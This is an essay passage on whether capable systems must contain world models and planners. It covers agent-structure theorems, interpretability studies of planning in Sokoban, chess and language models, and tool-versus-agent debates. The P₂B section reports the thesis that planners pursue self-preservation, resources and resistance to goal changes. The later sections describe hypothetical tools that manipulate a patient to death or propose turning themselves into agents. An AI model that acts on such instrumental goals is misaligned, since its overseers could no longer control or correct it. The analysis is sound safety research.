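Wentworth considers systems that robustly steer far-away parts of the world into a small set of their possible states. He wants a proof that such a system contains a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as systems become larger or optimise more powerfully. The search process is a part that takes in any of a broad range of goals, returns a plan, and doesn't otherwise interact with the rest of the system. It need not list the options one by one. The world model is a part that takes in observations and answers the search process's queries.

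The researcher Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a precise, proven theorem of this kind. Wentworth specified that a proof would get no credit if it showed only that a system behaves as if it had a world model, or if it applied only when the system can observe all of its surroundings.

Flint replied that the model and the planner may be impossible to separate. Suppose a program is planning a delivery without knowing which roads are open. It could generate many possible sets of open roads, check how well each fits the evidence, and adjust its route slightly to suit each one, with larger adjustments for those that fit better. If it repeats this many times, Flint expects it to reach the same route as a program that first works out which roads are probably open and then plans. But the first program's memory never contains an overall estimate of which roads are open. The first program generally needs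 more computation, so he thought it would be interesting to prove that the most efficient programs keep the model and the planner separate.

Altair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, outline how a theorem might look. They run every policy in a range of environments and keep only those that come within δ of ideal performance after t steps. To remove lookup tables, they also require that each policy has a description no longer than n, which still allows a short program that computes the same actions. Another way to remove a table is to add environments for which it has no rows. The result they hope for is

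struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

Here struct(π) measures how much agent structure a policy π has, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent with a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. Ideally, ε would shrink to zero as the policies run longer and get closer to perfect performance. Altair and colleagues say this is not yet even a conjecture, because they have not defined struct or most of the other terms.

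A limit on length rules out lookup tables but not simple rules of thumb. For example, the rule "stay against the left wall" works in any maze without loops and is far shorter than a planner. Altair and colleagues therefore want diverse environments, and they expect agents to outperform such rules over longer runs.

Dovetail would find a disproof of the conjecture just as exciting as a proof. If the conjecture is essentially false, some systems could perform reliably well in a wide range of environments without being agents inside, and Dovetail expects such systems to be less dangerous.

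### The world-model theorem

Researchers have made more progress on whether agent-like behaviour requires a world model than on whether it requires a planner. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if a system can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, we can work out from its policy how its environment responds to its actions.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, each of which the system can reach from any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another must not change over time. The system observes the state fully, has at least two actions, and follows a policy that gives exactly one action for each history and goal.

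Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals to achieve now, at the next step or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to carry out a ten-step repair or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. For every goal of depth n or less, the system's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would succeed with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, this robot must succeed with probability at least 0.72.

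Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and P̂ the estimate that we extract from the policy. Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the estimate is within 0.075 of the truth. Goals about a hundred times as deep would reduce the maximum error to 0.0075. The guarantee means little for rare events. With the same δ and n, the estimate for an event with a probability of 0.001 could be off by almost 0.005, so a capable system need not have learned much about that event.

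The method extracts the estimates by offering the system bets. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes. The robot succeeds if it presses a red button and the door then opens at most r times in ten pushes, or if it presses a green button and the door then opens more than r times. The button it presses first shows which outcome is more likely.

When r is 2, green wins with probability 0.62, so a perfect agent presses green. When r is 3, green wins with probability 0.35, so the agent presses red. We can infer from this switch alone that the door opens between about 26% and 35% of the time. With a thousand pushes instead of ten, the range would be only about 0.1 percentage points wide. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, but it can't be off by much without losing too many bets. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives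 a complete model of the environment.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

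The theorem does not extend to agents whose goals concern only the next step. A robot that must open a door in one step needs to know only which of two levers is more likely to work, so it will pull the same lever whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.5 and 0.4. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee even a rough estimate of the probabilities from such an agent's policy. This limit depends on how far ahead the goal lies, not on how far ahead the system computes. For example, a chess network that picks each move in one pass may still be playing for a win forty moves away.

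Two papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to policies that choose partly at random, provided δ is less than one half. A system allowed a shortfall of one half or more could choose every bet by tossing a coin, and nothing could be learned from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for a system that doesn't randomise. For example, if a perfect agent prefers a bet on three failed pushes in a row to a bet on one successful push, but prefers the bet on one success to a bet on four failures in a row, the door must open between 28% and 32% of the time.

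The result also holds when the system can't observe the true state, as long as the goals still refer to that state. If the goals refer only to observations, and every state produces the same observation, a perfect agent needs no knowledge of the underlying world.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that a system must remember differences between past observations that change what is likely to happen next, even if it is only required to perform well on average. Suppose a light will come on with probability 0.8 after one sequence of observations and 0.2 after another, and the latest observation is the same in both. If the system's memory is also the same in both cases, it has to bet the same way, so it wins half its bets when it could have won 80%, a relative shortfall of 37.5%. Any system that does better must therefore remember something that distinguishes the two sequences.

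This result is about what is inside the system, so it is closer to what Wentworth asked for. But a single stored bit is enough to tell the two sequences apart. Nayebi also stresses that the tests can't force a system to make distinctions they never reward.

### What a recoverable model shows

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the system uses that model to plan. Similarly, a reader could work out which roads are fast and which are slow from a book that lists the fastest route between every pair of towns, but the book doesn't plan routes.

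A lookup table meets the conditions of the theorem by Richens and colleagues if it has a row for every relevant situation and goal. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues, in reply to the lookup-table objection, that a table can only interpolate naively when it is given a new type of goal. This is a good practical reason to expect versatile systems to do some modelling as they run. But the theorem's proof requires competence only at a small set of simple bets, and a table can cover all of them.

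The table would not have to be very large. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 100 bets on each, the table needs 200,000 entries to list the first button to press for every bet. After that, the system only has to keep reaching the right state and taking the right action there. Another 400 entries could list the action to take in each state to get to any other. Cifuentes points out that the system could even move at random, because the goals set no time limit, so the only reasoning needed is at the first step. Someone could recover a full model of the environment from this table, although the program that uses it never simulates anything.

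The theorem therefore shows that a sufficiently general agent has information about how its environment works. It doesn't show that the agent predicts the results of its options before choosing one, or that it chooses its computations. The program with the table performs the same kind of lookup every time.

### The Go program with and without search

AlphaGo is a more realistic example of the same contrast. With its tree search, the program explicitly simulates how the game might continue after various moves and uses the results to pick one. Without the search, it runs the position through its policy network once and plays the highest-rated move. The world-model theorem doesn't apply to either version, because it requires competence at many goals and a Go program has only one.

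There is a good case for calling both versions agents. Each chooses moves that tend to lead to a win, responds to its opponent's moves, and keeps trying to win after a setback. Assuming that the program wants to win also helps to predict what either version will do. It would be strange if an opponent had to check the program's settings to find out whether they were playing an agent.

The conjecture about causal history may also hold for the version without search. A network trained on the games of human experts gets its skill from people who planned their moves. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained their chess networks on evaluations from Stockfish, a program that searches. But a network could also learn by playing at random and strengthening whatever wins. The conjecture would then be true only if this trial and error counts as agent-like architecture, which is the same difficulty as with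 evolution.

The case for reserving the word "planning" for the version with search is that search lets a program improve its decisions without more training. Given ten times as long, it can run more simulations and will often find a better move. The network alone gives the same answer however long we wait. Like the chess network BT4, it has no computations to choose between.

The two versions also differ when the goal changes. Suppose Black must now win by at least 20 points. A program that plays its simulated games to the end can score them under the new rule, so some moves that used to score well will now score badly. It may not adapt fully, because the network that guides its search learned under the old rule. The network alone will go on playing for a narrow win. *Orthogonality is expensive* makes a similar point about systems that learn what to do directly from rewards, without a separate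 model, goal and planner. A policy that is best for one reward may do very badly with another. Machine learning practitioners still favour such systems because much of the computation happens during training, so they need less when they run.

However, planning can't require the ability to use extra time. A program that always runs exactly 800 simulations before each move is still planning, although it can't spend longer on a hard position. On a looser definition, a system plans if something like a simulation inside it helps determine its choice. A network might do this within a single pass, with earlier layers working out likely replies and later layers comparing the results. The number of layers would limit how many consecutive steps it could take, but a larger network would have room for more. We can't tell from the network's moves whether this happens, because a lookup table could make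 the same moves.

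## Planning found inside trained networks

Researchers look for planning inside a network by reading and changing the numbers it computes as it runs. Much of this research uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to solve.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network to play Sokoban, with no planner or model of the game built in. At each step, the position passes through the same three layers three times before the network outputs a move, and the layers carry a memory from one step to the next. The network solved more levels when the experimenters let it run for a few steps before its first move. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues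 trained a network of the same design and found that six of these "thinking steps" raised its success rate by 4.7% and helped more on levels with long solutions.

Guez and colleagues took the benefit of extra time as a sign of planning. This is suggestive, but there are other explanations. For example, each layer mostly passes information between neighbouring squares, so extra passes would help distant parts of the board influence the move even if the network did not plan.

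### Reading a plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of this kind. They count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They looked for evidence of each of these in the network.

Bush and colleagues began with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). Each layer of this network holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. One probe used the numbers for a single square to predict the direction in which the player would next push a box off that square, if ever. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. A probe can succeed by computing the answer itself, so they also trained probes on the bare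 picture of the board. These did far worse, which suggests that the network had already computed much of what the first probes predicted.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted pushes on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Over successive passes, the paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the arrows first traced a short route that was blocked, then a longer one instead. The experimenters also made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network fifteen extra passes. Over those passes, the arrows matched the player's later moves increasingly well.

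Bush and colleagues tested whether the network acted on these plans in 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long path, and 200 where a box could. The network normally chose the short path. They then altered its activations so that the probe would read "never" along the short path and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, the player took the long path in 90% to 99% of attempts, and the box did so in 56% to 81%. Alterations of similar size based on untrained probes worked in 28% to 34% of attempts for the player and 4% to 32% for the box.

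These levels were designed to have two workable routes. On ordinary difficult levels, Taufeeque and colleagues could change a box's direction to one chosen in advance only 49% of the time. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted any that worked without obviously ruining the level. The network often failed to follow an altered plan that would have left a box permanently against a wall, and it usually returned to a better plan once the interference stopped. We would expect this if something in the network checks plans as well as storing them, but it doesn't show how the checking works.

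### How the network builds and rejects paths

A later study of the same design, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of the mechanism. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them and found 59 that carry paths. For instance, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store plans for two boxes that cross the same square at different times.

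When the experimenters erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

The connections between channels extend the paths. If a box is due to go right, one set of weights marks the next square to the right, and another set extends the path backward from the target. Weaker connections allow a path to turn, so it tends to continue straight until something blocks it. These weights encode where a box ends up after a push, so they are part of a world model. The world-model theorem shows only that someone could recover such a model from a capable system's choices, whereas this network uses the model to build its plans.

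Walls produce negative numbers in the path channels. When a path runs into a wall, the connections that extended it carry these negative numbers back along it and erase it, so another route can replace it. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative numbers at a wall positive, and the network drew a route straight through the wall. In a wider test on 512 levels, the same change preserved the adjoining part of a path in 85% of cases for the long-term channels, but only 49% for the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other uses.

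The numbers for one direction can also suppress those for another. In a level with two equally good routes, one starting down and the other right, the network represented both at first. The "down" numbers were slightly larger and suppressed the "right" numbers within a couple of steps. When the experimenters removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active and the network couldn't select either.

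Four more networks, trained separately, developed the same kinds of channels and connections, so the mechanism isn't an accident of one training run. The explanation is incomplete, because Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels and don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

### Pacing before acting

The Sokoban network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Each step loses 0.1 points and finishing a level earns 10, so a four-step circle is worthwhile if the extra computing time raises the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points.

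Taufeeque and colleagues examined 13,702 of these circles and concluded that most give the network time to improve its plan. Most circles begin within the first five steps of a level, before the network has made pushes it can't undo. They also tend to begin when the plan is poor. At the start of a circle, the probe's predictions of the later pushes scored 51 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 68 at the same point in other games. The score then rose about 60% faster per step during circles than at other times.

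In the most direct test, the experimenters stopped the network just as it was about to walk in a circle and held the game still for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, its moves for at least the next thirty steps were the same as when it had walked the circle first. Giving it six thinking steps at the start of every level also removed about three quarters of the early circles. Some circles are unrelated to planning, because the network also circles until time runs out once it has made a level impossible.

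Pacing is an unusual way to get computing time, and it is unclear whether it counts as a choice to compute more. A chess program can simulate moves without playing them, but this network has to make real moves to get more passes through its layers. Its pacing also depends on the situation, so it is not a fixed habit of waiting at the start.

Nobody has found an estimate inside the network of how much another step of computing would be worth. Pacing could come from a simpler rule, such as "don't push a box until one path is clearly best". The experimenters also trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. These networks replaced much of their pacing with standing still, and the total time they spent on the two hardly changed. But this adjustment happened through training, and we don't know whether a finished network would adjust if someone told it that the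 penalty for taking time had increased. Pacing therefore satisfies the argument from choosing computations only on the loose reading, which accepts a rule that training produced because of its good effects.

### Looking ahead in chess

Unlike the Sokoban network, which can add to its plan over many passes, a one-pass chess network has to do any planning within a single pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a fifteen-layer network from the Leela project. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

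Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each square, so Jenner and colleagues could test the squares one by one. They ran the network on a slightly changed board and copied the activations for a single square into its run on the original board. In the middle layers, the square of White's second move (h4 in the example) had far more influence than its current contents would suggest. Replacing its activations in layer 10 had an average effect large enough to lower a 50% probability of the correct first move to 13%. Doing the same for the most influential of the other 61 squares would have lowered it only to 37%.

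They also found a component that passes information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe could read White's second move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

These results concern difficult puzzles with one clearly best line, which a network could follow without comparing it with others. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for evidence of comparison in puzzles with an alternative line. Disrupting the squares that one line depended on often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh in a sequence, counting both players' moves, though the probe for the seventh was only slightly better than chance. How far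 ahead the network looks depends heavily on the type of position, so it doesn't seem to apply one general procedure to all positions.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* also reports that BT4 processes its candidate moves largely in parallel, along separate pathways. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% but gave 35.8% to a different move, a pawn capture, apparently because it overweighted defence.

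Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, show that this kind of failure is common. They worked out which move the network studied by Jenner and colleagues would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The signs of look-ahead were all still present: the square of the second move still mattered, though somewhat less, and a probe could read that move with up to 79% accuracy.

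The last layers had replaced the solution with a safer move, usually a quiet one instead of a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations in a late layer to put less emphasis on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the search that supplies the network's targets would have put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues think the network learned a preference for safety that works well in ordinary games but leads it to the wrong move here.

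### Planned rhymes

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, yet they can finish a couplet with a rhyme that makes sense. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers found activations that represented this word at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed these activations, the model often ended the second line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it.

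Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference in activations between first lines ending in one rhyme and first lines ending in another, and added it to the activations at a single point near the end of the first line. The second line then often ended in the new rhyme. To check whether the planned rhyme also affected the earlier words in the second line, they removed the last word of each second line and asked the model to complete it without seeing the first line. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words must have made that rhyme more likely. The researchers conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models.

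That may be too strong, because a model could also find its rhyme by looking back at the first line when it needs to. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested where models get the rhyme. In the largest models of three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced these activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. This produced the different rhyme 63% of the time at the best layer in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two changed their rhyme only when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the last word of the first line.

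For Qwen and Llama, then, a probe at the line break reads information that the model barely uses there. Changing the last word's activations does have an effect, but it may only alter the model's record of what it has to rhyme with, not any plan for the second line. The test used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% is a rough figure, but the contrast between the models is large.

### Networks trained to choose when to plan

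A language model can also write its plan out in words, and then we can see when it chooses to plan. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, trained a model to make this choice while playing a game. At each step, the model either writes a new plan before acting or continues with the old one. The expected benefit of a new plan is

A = E[V(new plan) − V(old plan)]

where V is the reward the model can expect if it follows a given plan. Planning is worthwhile if A is greater than the combined cost of writing the text, of the delay, and of the instability that comes from changing plans too often.

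The last of these drawbacks doesn't arise in the metalevel decision problem, where the system can ignore a result that doesn't help. A language model can't ignore a plan as easily, because the plan's text becomes part of the input for its next actions.

Paglieri and colleagues first tested how an untrained model, Llama-3.3-70B, performs when it plans at fixed intervals. They ran it in a partly visible, maze-like network of points and in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. In both, the model did best when it planned every few steps. It did worse when it never planned or planned at every step, even though planning at every step used the most computation. In the maze, the model backtracked most when it planned at every step. Telling the model to plan when necessary didn't work, because it tended to plan either always or never.

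They therefore trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, in two stages. In the first, it imitated 1,024 games of Crafter in which the larger model had planned at varying intervals. In the second, it learned by reinforcement, with a penalty for the length of its plans. The trained model did better than one that had imitated the same actions with the plans removed. It also slightly outscored the larger untrained model, 0.387 to 0.379, while writing 85% less text. Without the first stage, a model that had the option of planning learned less well than one that could only act.

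The formula describes what training should reward, and the model learns a habit of planning that roughly fits it, without calculating A. This habit is similar to the policy for selecting computations that Callaway and colleagues trained, except that a plan here leads to actions in a game rather than a single final choice. Models trained with a higher penalty planned less without losing much performance. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to do some of the planning internally, but perhaps the models had just become good enough at the game to need fewer plans.

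### What this means for the accounts of agency

The Sokoban network is the best candidate so far for what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that runs its own search to meet an objective. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues) presents it as a concrete example. The 2024 study, which shares several authors, had tentatively concluded that the network does not search, because it found no score attached to each plan. The later study argues that the strength of the network's activations along a path works as a score.

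One experiment makes it hard to say what objective this score represents. The 2025 study started the network with two half-built routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, though every extra step loses points. It normally takes short routes only because they reach the target sooner as it builds them, and the numbers it uses to choose between routes don't measure length. Taufeeque and colleagues think that the part of the network that estimates future points probably counts the squares along its paths, but the choice of route depends on which path connects first, not on this count. Like Flint's square-root program, the network finds good answers without relying on a measure of what makes them good. It still plans, since it predicts where pushes will lead and chooses its moves based on those predictions.

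The network already counted as an agent on accounts based on prediction, such as Dennett's, because "it wants to get the boxes onto the targets" predicts most of its moves. Looking inside helps with the cases where this prediction fails. The network can solve zigzag mazes up to 15 squares wide but fails on larger ones. Its mechanism gives us reason to expect such failures, because the numbers along a path fade with distance, but its goal does not. When Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the relevant connections by 20%, the network solved mazes up to 25 squares wide.

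The case for calling the network an agent is weaker under the causal test by Kenton and colleagues. The network revises its plan when it meets a wall, but as far as anyone has shown, its rule for planning and pacing changes only through more training. By that test, the agent is the network together with its training process.

These results give some support to Garrabrant's conjecture. Reinforcement learning rewarded only good play, yet it produced a planner with part of a world model. The competition between directions appeared within the first 1% of training. But the results come from one puzzle, and the network's grid-shaped memory suits that puzzle unusually well.

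Anyone who defines agency by internal structure also has to say how far a plan must control what the system does. Ma and Rui's results show that a probe can find a plan even when the model isn't using one. The chess puzzles are harder to classify. Disrupting the look-ahead makes the right move even less likely, so it does affect the output, but a preference for safety outweighs it. Someone who knew only that the network plays to win would expect the winning sacrifice, as would someone who had found that sacrifice in its middle layers. To predict the quiet move it actually plays, we also need to know what its last layers do.

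## Whether a system built only to plan becomes an agent in the world

The Sokoban network plays the moves it plans, as a chess engine does in a match. Other planners cannot carry out their plans. A route finder, for example, only displays its routes. One long-standing proposal for making powerful AI safe is to limit it to giving advice in the same way.

Karnofsky made this proposal in the critique that introduced the route-finder example. As *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes him, an agent and a tool both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the data they have. The agent then takes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a user, including the action's likely results and other options that score well. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, and so could choose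 whether it acted on the calculation or summarised it. IBM's Watson ran as an agent when it competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have displayed its top answers with a score for each.

He saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive anyone, because its instructions don't reward it for getting its advice accepted. This holds only if the program scores its plans and writes its summary separately. The forum post *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* discusses a program that only displays text but has to get rid of a patient's disease, and that chooses its report by the report's predicted effect. It might choose a prognosis so frightening that the patient despairs and dies, since the disease would then be gone at no expense.

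In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky called such tools "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", where an oracle is a system confined to answering questions. The name emphasises planning, which Karnofsky had treated as a single step. In a program that chooses its own computations, that step is a long series of choices, and the program carries out each one without asking the user.

### Actions on the way to an answer

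The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents both at getting things done and at working things out.

The first claim is mostly about speed. If a human check takes up half the time of every trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the rate of trading. Gwern's other example is advanced chess, in which people and engines play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, the engine suggested moves and the human, who might not be a grandmaster, picked among them. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by misclicking.

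Companies clearly want agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, collects announcements from 2025 in which OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Google promote them. But replacing a tool with an agent doesn't make the tool itself an agent. Gwern's second claim is more relevant here because it would apply even to a system meant only to answer questions.

The argument rests on a catalogue of choices that learning systems can make internally. While a network works on a single input, it can choose which parts to attend to, how long to keep computing, and when to consult an external memory. Training involves choosing which examples the network sees next and how far to adjust its weights after each batch. Other choices include what data to collect, how many layers the network should have, and how wide they should be. Engineers used to settle most of this by hand or by rule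 of thumb. Gwern cites dozens of systems that learn to do it, usually with better results. The catalogue ends with choices that affect an outside environment, where a system can try something and see what happens.

The benefit can be large when a program chooses its own data. Suppose it has to find a material's melting point, which lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether a sample melts at one temperature. It needs about 2,000 tests to narrow the answer down to one degree if it picks temperatures at random, but only ten if it always tests the middle of the remaining range. Gwern cites a general result of this kind for a toy problem, in which the number of examples a learner needs to reduce its error to ε is proportional to 1/ε if it takes whatever examples it gets, but to log(1/ε) if it picks them.

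AlphaGo's networks first learned as a tool would, by predicting the moves in a collection of human games, and reached professional strength. They became superhuman by playing against themselves. Gwern explains that few random Go positions are worth studying, whereas a program that plays its best moves and learns from the results keeps reaching more useful ones.

All this makes a good case that choosing computations and data improves a system's answers, but a much weaker case that the system will act on the world. The melting-point program outputs temperatures, and AlphaGo's self-play took place on simulated boards. A separate program that tries out a thousand network designs doesn't make the winning network an agent either. Sometimes very little choice gives most of the benefit. Gwern mentions a result about queues in which comparing two queues, instead of joining one at random, achieves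 nearly all of the possible reduction in waiting.

Choosing data is the first item in the catalogue that can involve acting outside the system. An image classifier that can search the web for informative pictures will learn more than one that can't, and a system that can run experiments will learn more still. Gwern says that there is no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only layers, and that a system can do more the more of these layers it models and controls. This seems right about capability. But somebody has to grant permission for each further layer, and a designer can stop at any of them.

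Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can always limit itself to communicating, so the policies open to an agent, Π_agent, include all those open to a tool, Π_tool. The best policy in the larger set can't be worse:

max V(π) over Π_agent ≥ max V(π) over Π_tool

Here V(π) is how well policy π performs. Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where acting doesn't help, and that it looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploring.

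The proof needs both, because it compares the best policies that exist, not the ones that training will find. Suppose a tool has 10 possible answers to try, and an agent has the same 10 answers plus 90 actions. If each spreads 1,000 trials evenly, the tool tests each answer 100 times, while the agent tests each option only 10 times. Unless some of the 90 actions are much better than the answers, the agent may well end up with the worse choice. Gwern acknowledges that the two sides of the inequality can also be equal, as they are for a hospital that wants accurate diagnoses and counts any treatment without a doctor's approval as a failure. In a 2019 report that Gwern lists as further reading, Drexler argued that narrow tools will win out economically despite the advantages of agency.

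### Planning to plan better

Gwern briefly mentions another danger. A tool clever enough to plan its own planning might find subgoals that help with almost any goal, and the part that does this planning might pursue them. Ramana Kumar and Daniel Kokotajlo turned this idea into a general thesis in *P₂B* (2021), whose title stands for "Plan to P₂B Better".

1. A planner predicts what its possible actions would lead to, and takes the ones with good predicted consequences.
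2. If no single obvious action will achieve its goal, it has to leave part of the work to something else, usually itself at a later time.
3. That later planner will do better with more data, better algorithms, more resources, or other planners that share its goal.
4. So for almost any goal, good plans include steps towards more or better planning.

An everyday example is a person who looks up from a phone while walking through a building. The glance shows where the door handle is, so the person can plan better a moment later. Kumar and Kokotajlo then go through the instrumental goals, meaning subgoals useful for almost any final goal, that Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had listed. Self-preservation keeps a planner with the right goal in existence. Money gives it more options. Resisting changes to its goal ensures that whatever does the planning tomorrow still has the same goal.

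One objection is that the thesis is trivial, because if "planner" and "better" are broad enough, anything that helps with a goal counts as better planning. Kumar and Kokotajlo reply "fair enough", and defend the thesis as a useful way to frame questions about agency, not as an important discovery. A reader pointed out that the framing can also be reversed. Better planning could be described as a way to acquire resources, since it lets a planner use resources it couldn't use before.

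Another reader objected that an optimal policy could be stored in a lookup table, which has no planning to improve but would still tend to seek power and stay alive, because both help with most goals. The reply was that Kumar and Kokotajlo count anything that behaves like a planner as one, so a table whose actions gain resources is improving its planning in their sense. That answers the objection but makes the thesis still closer to a definition. The table does show that a system can seek power without improving any internal planning. Its entries specify actions that gather resources because resources raise the chance of success, which is a fact about the environment.

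Better planning must also be worth the time it takes, like any other computation. Suppose a system could spend 20 hours on improvements that make it 30% more productive afterwards. If it has 100 hours in total, it gets through (100 − 20) × 1.3 = 104 hours' worth of work. If it has 50 hours, it gets through only 39. The improvements are worth making when the deadline is more than about 87 hours away. When asked about this sort of trade-off, one of the two replied that for almost all goals it is best to work mostly on better planning and think about the goal itself only occasionally. That may be sound advice for someone who hopes to found a company in ten years, but a player who followed it in a ten-minute chess game would lose.

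A larger problem with the first premise is that Kumar and Kokotajlo say they use "planning" to include carrying out the plan. They suggest "planning-acting" as a clumsier name for it. Their thesis is therefore about systems that already act. Karnofsky's tool stops once it has displayed its results, so it doesn't satisfy the premise, and the argument can't show that such a tool would start to act.

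### What a chess program lacks

A chess program can choose computations all day without ever trying to get a faster processor, although a faster processor would help it win. So it can be true that a step would improve a system's planning while the system never takes that step. A planner chooses

argmax E_M[U | a], with a in A

where A is the set of options it considers, M is the model it uses to predict their results, and U is its measure of success. An extra processor can affect this choice only through these three things, and in a chess program none of them mentions processors.

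The program's model covers positions and legal moves. If the program estimates the value of its own simulations, it also has a model of what a simulation might reveal, but it has no model of the machine it runs on. In the comments on the post *Tools want to become agents*, one reader proposed that a tool starts to become an agent when it can represent its own internal details and predict the effect of changing them. Another replied that knowing how it works doesn't give a system goals. The first comment concerns the model (M) and the second concerns the goals (U), and a program that sought hardware would need both.

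To acquire a processor, a system would need an option that leads to one, such as placing an order or persuading a person to place one. A chess program can only run another simulation or stop and move. The Go program built by Hay and colleagues could also save unused simulations for later moves. None of the other programs comes as close to building up a resource, but the saved simulations came from an allowance that the experimenters had fixed.

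The measure of success also has to cover a long enough period. In a ten-minute game, nothing the system orders will arrive before the game ends. A reader of *Tools want to become agents* imagined a machine with one module for problems of type A and another for type B. Asked to solve a type-A problem as cheaply as possible, it sells the type-B module on eBay and counts the proceeds as a saving. The machine can model and change itself, but its measure of success ends with the current problem, so it gets rid of capacity that Kumar and Kokotajlo would expect it to accumulate.

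Even with all of this, the program would have to find the plan. It might do so by searching through every message it could send, or because training had rewarded similar plans, but it would never find the plan by searching through chess moves.

Whether the system can carry out its plans itself matters less than one might expect. *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool that has to find the best plan for some goal using only the resources its owner controls, which include the tool itself. If the tool is very capable, the best plan for almost any goal may be "turn me into an agent with that goal", or a complicated plan that has this as a side effect. Telling the tool to suggest a plan and then stop would make it stop, but wouldn't limit what the plan can contain, as the post's author answered when some readers raised this objection. To produce such a plan, the tool would still need a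 model that includes itself and its owner. Google Maps has no such model, so its routes will never include a step that turns it into an agent.

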